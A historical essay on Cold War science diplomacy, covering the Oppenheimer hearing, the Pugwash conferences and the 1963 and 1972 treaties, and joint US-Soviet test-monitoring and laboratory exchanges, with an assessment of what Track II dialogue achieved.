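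The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, although it found him loyal and unusually discreet. Time's *A Matter of Character* reports that the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future work for the government. The board said the programme would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically. It concluded that his opposition had affected the country's security, "whatever the motivation". By this standard, an adviser could be judged a security risk for giving honest advice that proved influential.

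The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before Oppenheimer's consultancy was due to expire. Its majority avoided the board's reasoning, writing that Oppenheimer "was, of course, entitled to his opinion" in the 1949 debate (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The majority relied instead on his continuing association with Chevalier and on six examples of dishonesty, one of which still came from the hydrogen bomb debate. Oppenheimer had told the board that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous", although Seaborg had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should not build the bomb.

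Thomas Murray, who voted with the majority but wrote his own opinion, was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. Henry Smyth, a physicist, dissented. He pointed out that after years of surveillance there was "no indication in the entire record" that Oppenheimer had ever divulged a secret.

The case against Oppenheimer's character had some substance. He admitted that his wartime story about Chevalier was a "tissue of lies", and the physicist Freeman Dyson thought that an unknown scientist who had done the same would certainly have lost his clearance. But Groves had learned of the lie during the war and kept him on, and the commission, with Strauss as a member, had cleared him in 1947. The hearing turned up some new evidence about Oppenheimer's honesty, but his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and the enemies it made him were more likely the reason for reopening the matter.

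In October 2014 the Energy Department, the commission's successor, released the full transcript. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* cites scholars' view that the previously secret testimony tends to exonerate Oppenheimer. On 16 December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the process had broken the commission's rules. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, Granholm (2022) went further than her order and spoke of bias in the proceedings and of Oppenheimer's loyalty.

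### Did the case silence other scientists?

Strauss, at least, hoped that scientists would become more guarded in public. When the Fuchs case broke in February 1950, he told Hoover that it would make many men in Fuchs's profession "very careful of what they say publicly".

Many scientists objected openly to the Oppenheimer verdict. Colleagues at Los Alamos petitioned on his behalf, and the Federation of American Scientists recorded protests by 214 scientists at the Argonne laboratory and by the council of the American Physical Society. Physicists at Los Alamos later shunned Teller. But defending a famous colleague was easier than opposing a weapons programme from inside, and advisers who kept quiet to protect their clearances would have left little evidence.

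The historian Jessica Wang argues in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999) that much of the damage came before the 1954 hearing. She describes how loyalty investigations in the late 1940s narrowed what scientists felt able to say and pushed their organisations towards quiet lobbying. In her account, the hearing confirmed a change that less prominent people had already felt. But it also showed that even the most eminent adviser in the country was now at risk.

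Scientific advice to presidents nevertheless revived quickly. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower appointed James Killian as his science adviser and moved a committee of scientists into the White House. Its early members included Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both opposed the hydrogen bomb and testified for Oppenheimer. They argued for limits on nuclear testing, which Teller and Strauss opposed, and Eisenhower listened to them. Sarah Bridger's *Scientists at War* (2015) describes advisers of this generation who believed they could restrain the arms race from inside the government.

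This is good evidence that the case did not end dissent among government scientists, but it is weaker evidence about scientists without Rabi's standing. The revival also depended on a president who wanted a second opinion. Richard Nixon did not want one, and he abolished the committee in 1973 after members criticised his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

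## The Pugwash meetings and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe could give Eisenhower their views on nuclear testing, but in the mid-1950s Western scientists had almost no way to discuss nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists. The Pugwash conferences provided a way from 1957. Admirers credit these meetings with helping to produce the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The 1972 treaty may be the best Cold War example of scientists changing a rival government's mind, but their influence on it is very hard to prove.

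### From the manifesto to Nova Scotia

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London about the hydrogen bomb, which became known as the Russell-Einstein manifesto. It called for an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests, and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the danger. Nine of its eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). The signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died that April, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a prominent communist, who had turned down Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939.

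No Soviet scientist signed the manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, whose reply went through the Communist Party leadership. In a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, Fabian Lüscher describes the reply as cautiously positive. But Skobeltsyn wanted to meet and edit the text first, and Russell published it without his changes.

The conference took another two years to arrange. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, and the other organisers had trouble finding money. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and the Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton both offered to pay. The organisers accepted Eaton's offer, which required them to meet at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists gathered there in July 1957.

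Later meetings were held in different countries and usually lasted three to five days. A small Continuing Committee of American, British and Soviet scientists chose whom to invite. Participants read one another's papers beforehand and agreed not to tell outsiders who had said what. The organisers set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged picnics and concerts where people could talk more freely. Leo Szilard, who attended the first conference, particularly valued its informal conversations. In an account he drafted that August, later published as *Leo Szilard*, he described how a man might listen and answer with only a frown or a smile. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

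Eaton soon became an embarrassment. He was friendly with Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and loved publicity. The conference was due to meet in Moscow that year, but American scientists kept withdrawing because they feared attacks at home during a presidential election. The organisers postponed it twice. Sachse recounts that the American participants publicly distanced themselves from Eaton that September. The Soviet organisers, who controlled the press in Moscow, then kept him quiet at the conference.

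Giving up Eaton's money left the American Pugwash group short of funds. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises research on Pugwash that Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, had supported, including a review by the historian Paul Rubinson. In 1963 the American group thought it needed $50,000 a year, roughly half a million dollars today, but in most years it managed on about half that. The Ford Foundation did not give substantial help until 1965.

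### The Soviet delegates

The Soviet delegation of 1957 had four members, all approved by the party leadership. Three were scientists from the Academy of Sciences: Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin, and Alexander Topchiev, a chemist and party member who led the group. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

In August 1957, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed using the scientists' movement to strengthen the Soviet demand for a test ban. The party ordered a press campaign, and within weeks 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's latest proposal. Before the second conference, in 1958, the Soviet delegates received twelve pages of instructions on what to argue and how to respond to disagreements.

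Critics in the West called Pugwash a communist front. A US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of the conferences in 1961, and the British government at first took a similar view. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that some later historians have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Soviet hardliners, by contrast, accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

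The critics were right that Moscow picked the delegates and told them what to say. But Lüscher found that the delegates were also loyal to their foreign colleagues and tried to satisfy both sides. Topchiev's report on the first conference mentioned fierce political arguments without explaining them. It emphasized the "common language" that scientists could find, which helped him justify going to more meetings.

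Western governments also tried to manage their own scientists. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of one official advisory board to hold separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The British Foreign Office, once it decided the conferences were useful, tried to influence who went and what they said.

Moscow's control also helped make the meetings worthwhile. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". A few leaders made the decisions in the Soviet Union, and the scientists they trusted to travel abroad could sometimes reach them. American scientists were freer to criticise their government, but most had less access to it. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written much of the Franck Report, were both outsiders to their own governments.

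The disadvantage was that independent Soviet scientists could not attend the conferences. Andrei Sakharov, by then a dissident, wrote to them in 1975 and 1982, but the second letter never reached the meeting he wrote it for. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, interprets the letters as criticizing both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits that Pugwash's structure placed on its dialogue.

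### The test ban

Test ban negotiators needed scientists because governments disagreed about which tests they could detect. Explosions in the air scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Small underground tests are harder to identify because they look much like earthquakes on a seismometer.

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met officially in Geneva to work out how to police a nuclear test ban. They agreed on a network of roughly 170 to 180 staffed stations around the world, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Political negotiations opened that autumn, and the nuclear powers suspended testing. But new data from American underground tests soon showed that the network would leave far more tremors unidentified than the experts had thought. The Americans wanted to reopen the technical findings, which Moscow saw as going back on the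 agreement. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing.

By then Pugwash had better connections. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the economist Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960, shortly after John Kennedy won the election, and went on to advise him. According to Sachse, they made the first contact between the new administration and the Soviet government. Wiesner also got to know Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts in Geneva.

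At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed automatic seismic stations. Each country would have sealed instruments on its territory that it could not tamper with unnoticed, and outsiders would check the recordings. If these "black boxes" could identify more of the earthquakes, inspectors would need to visit the sites of fewer tremors. Moscow regarded the inspectors as spies. In December, Khrushchev took up the idea and offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

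The Americans wanted eight to ten inspections, and later seven. Khrushchev was angry because he believed American representatives had told his side that three or so would be enough. The American negotiator Arthur Dean denied having said this. Wiesner had also discussed possible numbers with Fedorov, and may have added to the confusion by suggesting how the two sides might compromise. If so, this informal contact did some harm, because Soviet officials mistook one man's guess about a bargain for an offer.

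The two governments gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. It needed neither inspectors nor sealed seismic "black boxes". American seismologists did not set up stations near the main Soviet test site until 1986.

Sachse calls the contacts made at Pugwash "instrumental" in keeping the test-ban effort alive through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. They probably helped, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had other private contacts too. From October 1962 the magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between them in person. The Cuban missile crisis that month also gave both leaders a strong reason to agree on something. The black boxes are good evidence that an idea from Pugwash could reach Khrushchev quickly, but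 the treaty he signed did not use them.

Rubinson's *Crucified on a Cross of Atoms* (2011) is more critical. It argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped keep nuclear deterrence dominant and make a complete test ban impossible. The partial ban reduced fallout, but both countries continued to develop new warheads through underground tests.

### Why a defence could be dangerous

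An anti-ballistic missile intercepts and destroys incoming missiles or their warheads. In the early 1960s both superpowers were working on them, and the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow. Some American scientists had come to believe that a nationwide defence would make nuclear war more likely, although such systems seemed harmless to most people because interceptors kill nobody.

Some invented numbers illustrate their argument. Suppose two rivals each have 500 missiles with three warheads apiece. One attacks first, firing 1,000 of its 1,500 warheads, two at each enemy missile, and destroys 90 percent of the missiles. The victim has 50 missiles left and fires their 150 warheads at the attacker's cities. No government could gain anything worth that loss, so neither side attacks.

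Now give each side 150 interceptors to protect its cities, and assume that each interceptor stops one warhead.

| Attack on cities | Warheads fired | Warheads that arrive without interceptors | Warheads that arrive with 150 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a side with all its missiles | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| By a side that has just lost 90 percent of its missiles | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The interceptors are nearly useless against a full attack, but they stop all of the retaliation. The side that strikes first also has 500 warheads in reserve, far more than the victim's interceptors could stop. In a crisis, each government would know that it might save its cities by attacking first, and that its rival could be thinking the same. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for a situation in which neither side is tempted to strike first.

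The interceptors would also speed up the arms race. The number of warheads that get through in retaliation is

warheads that arrive = (share that survives × total warheads) − interceptors.

If only a tenth of its warheads would survive an attack, a country has to add ten to offset each interceptor its rival adds. It could put six warheads on each missile instead of three. Its 50 surviving missiles would then carry 300 warheads, and 150 would get through, as before. But the country would have doubled its arsenal, and the extra warheads would look to its rival like preparation for a first strike.

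Submarines made the danger smaller than this example suggests, because an attacker could not find most of them. If half the warheads survived, 600 would get past the interceptors, and a first strike would still be suicidal. Real interceptors would also have missed often. But a cautious government has to assume that its rival's defence might work, so even a poor system can lead to a build-up. The United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile in 1970, and officials had justified this partly by pointing to Soviet defences.

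### How the argument may have reached Moscow

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that Pugwash changed Soviet policy on missile defence. In his account, American scientists persuaded influential Soviet scientists, who passed the argument to political leaders, and the leaders became willing to accept limits.

The evidence for the first step is good. In January 1964, at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, was deeply sceptical. By the end of the year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to smaller meetings in between. Other accounts of his views differ somewhat, but his initial resistance makes sense. A warning that defences might tempt someone to strike first would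 have sounded odd to him because Soviet military plans still called for doing so if an American attack seemed imminent.

Most of the persuading probably happened in those smaller meetings. Participants at the Moscow conference had suggested a separate Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side until 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits this group and Pugwash together with a "radical change" in Moscow's position, and says the full conferences were too large for this kind of persuasion. But the study group would hardly have existed without them, because before the conferences Soviet and American scientists did not know one another well enough to start one.

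It is much harder to show that the scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders. They had the opportunity, because some of them, or their superiors in the Academy, knew Leonid Brezhnev, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin and the few others who made decisions on arms control. The leaders also followed the meetings. In 1967 they noticed that a leading Soviet scientist had spoken for limits at a Pugwash conference while a military official in the same delegation opposed them. That December, Soviet officials attended a session of Doty's group.

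There are very few records of scientists making the case to leaders. One of the clearest is a secret letter Sakharov sent to the party leadership in July 1967, urging it to accept an American proposal that both countries give up missile defence. But Sakharov did not belong to the Pugwash group, and the party refused to let him publish his views.

If Soviet scientists had been trying to convince Kosygin that missile defences would lead to more offensive missiles, they had not succeeded by June 1967, three years after the scientists' discussions had begun. That month he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument. Kosygin rejected it and said that the problem was the weapons that kill people, not the ones that protect them.

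Moscow's position changed over the next two years, and its diplomats began to describe missile defence as destabilising. Evangelista takes this as a sign that somebody had taught Soviet leaders the argument. That may be true, but diplomats often support a proposal with arguments the other side likes, whether or not they believe them.

Evangelista did find useful material in the archives of the Academy, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He calls a report by Millionshchikov on the first fifteen years of Pugwash "particularly valuable". Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the treaty, to persuade the government to keep supporting his group. He was in a position to know what had happened, but he also had a strong reason to claim credit.

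Much of the testimony from the Western side has the same problem. Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash* reports that Rotblat credited Millionshchikov and another physicist, Lev Artsimovich, with shaping Soviet policy on missile defence. Rubinson's review cites people closely involved in negotiating both treaties who gave Pugwash direct credit. These are informed opinions, but Rotblat had spent much of his life on the conferences, and some of the American officials had attended them.

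Better records may never appear, because the organisers preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and many government papers on nuclear policy are still secret. Kraft and Sachse suggest that historians should worry less about influence in the narrow sense and study Pugwash as a place where science met politics. That approach is reasonable for historians, but it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to set up a similar dialogue.

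### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders had several reasons to limit missile defence that had nothing to do with Pugwash. Their own programme was expensive and had gone badly, and some of their experts doubted that any system could stop a large attack. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. If they already thought defence was hopeless, they could get an agreement by giving up something of little value.

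American progress on missile defence may have mattered more. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited system of its own. The Senate voted to go ahead on 24 June 1968, and three days later Gromyko said that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. Supporters of the American system concluded that building it had persuaded the Soviets to negotiate. The vote came too soon before Gromyko's statement to have caused it, but Moscow had known about the planned system for months. Once official talks began in November 1969, Soviet negotiators pressed for an agreement on defences alone, as a country would if it expected to lose a race to build them.

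Soviet leaders could also have learned the stability argument from official talks. McNamara had presented it to Kosygin in person, and American negotiators repeated it for more than two years. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke a deadlock in the talks through a back channel. Kissinger had attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s.

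The Americans also wanted more than stability from the 1972 treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union in negotiating it. The two governments could therefore agree on the same limits without sharing a theory of nuclear war.

How much Pugwash mattered depends largely on whether Soviet leaders still believed around 1969 that missile defence could work. They would probably have accepted limits without hearing from any scientist if they had already given up on an effective defence. Evangelista thinks they still had hopes for one. In that case, the desire for an agreement seems too weak a reason to give it up, and the stability argument matters much more. The available records do not show which is true. Even if Evangelista is right, American officials were making the same stability argument,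 though Soviet leaders had more reason to trust it from their own scientists. The safest conclusion is that Pugwash made Soviet agreement somewhat more likely and perhaps quicker.

### Six claims about Track II dialogue

Supporters of Track II dialogue usually give two reasons for its value. First, unofficial participants can explore ideas that a diplomat could not mention without seeming to make an offer. They understand what worries their own governments, and they take the promising ideas home. Second, people who meet repeatedly learn to trust one another, which makes misunderstandings less likely and agreements easier to keep. These reasons rest on six more specific claims, and the dispute over missile defence supports some much better than others.

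| Claim | Evidence from Pugwash and missile defence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | American scientists had worked out the argument at home | None |
| Participants change their minds | Millionshchikov became more sympathetic to limits during 1964 | Strong |
| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Soviet scientists had few other ways to discuss the subject with Americans | Weak |
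| They carry the ideas to their governments and change policy | They had access to leaders, but few records show them using it | Weak |
| Governments share information and participants build trust | The scientists came to trust one another; no sign that governments exchanged their plans | None for information, strong for trust |
| The resulting policy is better for both sides | The treaty improved relations but did little to slow the arms race | Weak |

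On missile defence, the Pugwash meetings spread an existing idea, which is surprising because people often praise them as a source of new thinking. The 1962 black-box proposal is a better example of an idea that participants worked out together, though governments did not adopt it.

On the third claim, Soviet scientists could have read the argument against missile defence in American journal articles, as Sakharov's letter suggests. But those articles mostly explained why it was bad for the United States. At Pugwash and in Doty's group, an American could explain why it was bad for the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again a few months later. The Soviet scientists who accepted the argument without such meetings seem to have been unusually independent, and Brezhnev was more likely to listen to others.

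The trust that developed was mostly between scientists. There is little sign that it spread to officials, or that either government became more confident that the other would keep its word. The treaty did not depend on that confidence, because both governments could check compliance with satellites and radar.

Pugwash is also a convenient case because it is famous for succeeding. Studying it can show how a dialogue might change policy, but not how often dialogues do. Kubbig draws three conditions for success from it: a subject raised at the right moment, a lasting network, and a strategy of looking for common interests. Without comparing Pugwash with dialogues that failed, nobody can tell whether these conditions caused its success. The choice of case is still defensible if most dialogues achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal, because the value of funding them then depends mainly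 on the rare successes. Karnofsky is impressed that a group with so little money may have had such an effect, but doubts that donors can still find similar bargains.

The Soviet delegates also had unusual access to their leaders, and anyone proposing a Pugwash for AI would need to find participants with similar access.

The treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972 banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Together, the treaty and this agreement were the first American-Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Both governments now said publicly that defences could be destabilising, which made later negotiations easier.

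Limiting missile defence had little direct effect on the arms race. Neither side had been about to build a defence that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly. But scientists could not have known in 1964 how difficult missile defence would be, so limiting it was a sensible precaution.

In the 1960s the Japanese participants at Pugwash, like most of the Japanese public, were committed to abolishing nuclear weapons, while the Americans and Soviets started their discussions from deterrence. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed the American and Soviet approach, since it depended on each country remaining able to destroy the other. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

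## Test monitoring and laboratory exchanges, 1986 to the 1990s

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which put the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences under strain. He said this plan for defences in space would make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete". Soviet and American scientists revived the case against missile defence that their predecessors had discussed at Pugwash. Within a few years they were also doing fieldwork together, first near a Soviet test site and then on a Soviet warship. In the 1990s, nuclear weapons designers from the United States, Russia and China began visiting one another's laboratories.

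### Velikhov's committee

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had developed high-powered lasers. Soviet leaders had already asked him to help review proposals for a Soviet space-based defence, and the reviews had exposed the weaknesses of such a defence. After Reagan's speech, Velikhov organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputy was Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Academy's Space Research Institute.

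Sagdeev led studies that advised against building a Soviet SDI and recommended much cheaper countermeasures. An attacker can add decoys, use missiles that are harder to detect because their engines burn out sooner, or attack the defender's satellites. If each countermeasure costs less than overcoming it, the defender falls further behind with every round. The Soviet Union never built a matching system. The studies probably deserve only part of the credit, because earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions and the cheaper option suited a government short of money.

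The committee also wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, and its chairman, Frank von Hippel, a physicist and grandson of James Franck, replied in April 1983 that they wanted the 1972 treaty "strengthened rather than weakened". In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran describe the visits and joint planning that followed. All three took part, so they know who proposed what, but they are not neutral judges of how much these exchanges mattered.

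Velikhov soon had better access to the Soviet leadership than any Soviet scientist at Pugwash is known to have had. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev, one of its younger members, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became the Soviet leader three months later, and Velikhov became a close adviser. Gorbachev's first arms-control initiative was a moratorium on Soviet underground tests, starting on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He later extended it through 1986, but Reagan did not join it.

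### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American opponents of a test ban said that nobody could verify one. Some claimed that the Soviets could reduce the seismic signal of an explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern. Von Hippel and his co-authors call that figure exaggerated.

In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Von Hippel offered to look for Western backers. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan, which he presented at a Moscow workshop in May 1986. Velikhov needed his government's permission after all and spent a weekend getting it. On 28 May he signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

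The agreement provided for three seismic stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment six weeks later. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban. The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year. It began with surface instruments and planned to install permanent ones in 300-foot boreholes. It expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons.

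The seismologists chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use. Two recordings that a Norwegian array made on the same day in 1979 show the advantage. The one between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz shows a distant earthquake, while the one between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz shows a sharp spike from a Soviet nuclear test of only half a kiloton (500 tons of TNT).

The Reagan administration was divided over the project. DeWind's connections there helped speed up permission to ship the seismometers, and NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from some officials. But Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred device for measuring large explosions. The Soviets said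 this was the wrong delegation for that, and their seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988.

The project had its quickest effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first time it had adopted a binding moratorium. NRDC attributed the vote to moderates who thought Moscow's attitude to verification might be changing. The instruments had been in Kazakhstan for only a month, during a Soviet moratorium, and had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, so the moderates were responding to the Soviets' decision to let Americans in.

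The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate that autumn. A moratorium became law in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The law also required the government to negotiate a complete ban, and the talks produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States has signed but never ratified.

Better instruments alone could not have settled the matter. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that seismic networks could identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller explosions are easier to hide, so every network has a threshold below which it cannot reliably identify them. Whether a treaty is verifiable therefore depends on how much undetected cheating a government can tolerate, and people who disagreed about Soviet motives also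 disagreed about how much was tolerable.

### Why the rock mattered

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate had not approved it, but both sides said they were observing it. In the 1980s many Americans believed that the Soviets were cheating, and the evidence depended on how seismologists converted a tremor's magnitude into the explosion's energy, or yield.

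Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole unit means ten times as much ground motion. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these formulas for nuclear tests in hard rock, with yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)

The old, stable rock under Kazakhstan carries seismic waves well, while the younger and hotter rock under Nevada absorbs more of their energy. The same bomb therefore produces a larger seismic magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

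Suppose the Soviets test a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08. An analyst who has only the Nevada formula would work backwards from that figure:

log(yield) = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, which gives a yield of about 470 kilotons.

A legal test would look like one three times over the limit. The same mistake makes much smaller tests look illegal too.

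| True yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude | Yield according to the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 38 kilotons |
| 44 kilotons | 5.68 | 150 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 320 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 470 kilotons |

The size of the error depends on the formulas used. A slightly different pair, in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives an estimate of about 420 kilotons for a 150-kiloton Soviet test.

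American officials knew that the two sites differed, but not everyone trusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it in 1977 to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that had looked like 300 kilotons, and that within a year Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit. The suspicion was understandable, since an adjustment that makes violations disappear is convenient for a government that wants to keep a treaty. But by the formulas above, a Soviet test that the Nevada formula puts at 300 kilotons was about 93. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that analysts had still not allowed properly for the geology, and that the charges of cheating were incorrect. Seismologists had also used surface waves, a different part of the signal, to estimate yields, and found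 that the seven largest Soviet tests at the eastern Kazakh site between 1976 and 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

On 14 September 1988, the Soviets let American experts measure a test on site, which allowed a direct check of seismic estimates. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from the seismic signals, very close to the on-site result. Their method had an uncertainty factor of 1.28, so there was about a two-in-three chance that the true yield was between 88 and 145 kilotons. With the same uncertainty, a test exactly at the limit could easily produce an estimate of 190 kilotons, so a single high estimate was weak evidence of a violation.

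The governments, not NRDC, arranged that test. NRDC's own calibration work was much smaller. In September 1987 the American and Soviet seismologists set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan, two of 9 tons and one of 20. The 20-ton charge blew out through the surface and produced a weaker signal than either of the others, so the way a small charge is buried can affect the signal more than its size does.

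### Site visits and the Black Sea experiment

Velikhov used his connection with NRDC to open other secret sites. In 1987 he took an American group that included three members of the House to a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government said the radar violated the 1972 treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar unsuitable for directing a missile defence, but its location was still illegal. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviets began to tear the radar down.

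That year another group visited a laser site in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had described as part of a Soviet version of SDI. They found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they had failed to detect a reflection even from a satellite carrying a special reflector.

The most ambitious demonstration concerned ship-launched cruise missiles. American ones could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, so the Soviets wanted a treaty to limit them. American negotiators replied that nobody could tell a nuclear-armed missile from a conventional one without an intrusive inspection. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov secured the cruiser *Slava* for one day, 5 July 1989, with a nuclear-armed missile in one of its launchers.

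Warheads contain a little plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. A Soviet detector strapped to a helicopter picked up the neutrons from as far as 70 metres away. On deck, Soviet and American physicists measured the warhead's gamma rays with separate instruments.

The experiment disproved the claim that inspectors would have to open a missile to find a warhead. The method was less useful against a navy that wanted to cheat, because a detector that works at 70 metres cannot search an ocean, and the *Slava*'s crew was not trying to hide anything. Gamma rays can also show what a warhead is made of, which governments normally keep secret. The two countries did not need the method in the end, because in 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw nuclear cruise missiles from ships without verification.

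The Federation and the Soviet committee also studied how to verify the destruction of warheads. One problem was that neither side could be sure how much plutonium the other had made. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland showed that inspectors could estimate a reactor's lifetime output of plutonium by measuring trace elements in its graphite, which change as neutrons hit them. An American government laboratory found the technique accurate, but no arms-control agreement has used it.

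### The Russian laboratories

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, US officials began to worry that Russia could not guard its nuclear material or pay the people who looked after it. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992. Scientists from both countries' laboratories then worked together on basic physics and on securing nuclear material, while the US government's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid for much wider assistance. From 1994 to 2005 the scientists also ran an exchange on the safety and security of warheads. The two sides met as equals, since the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715.

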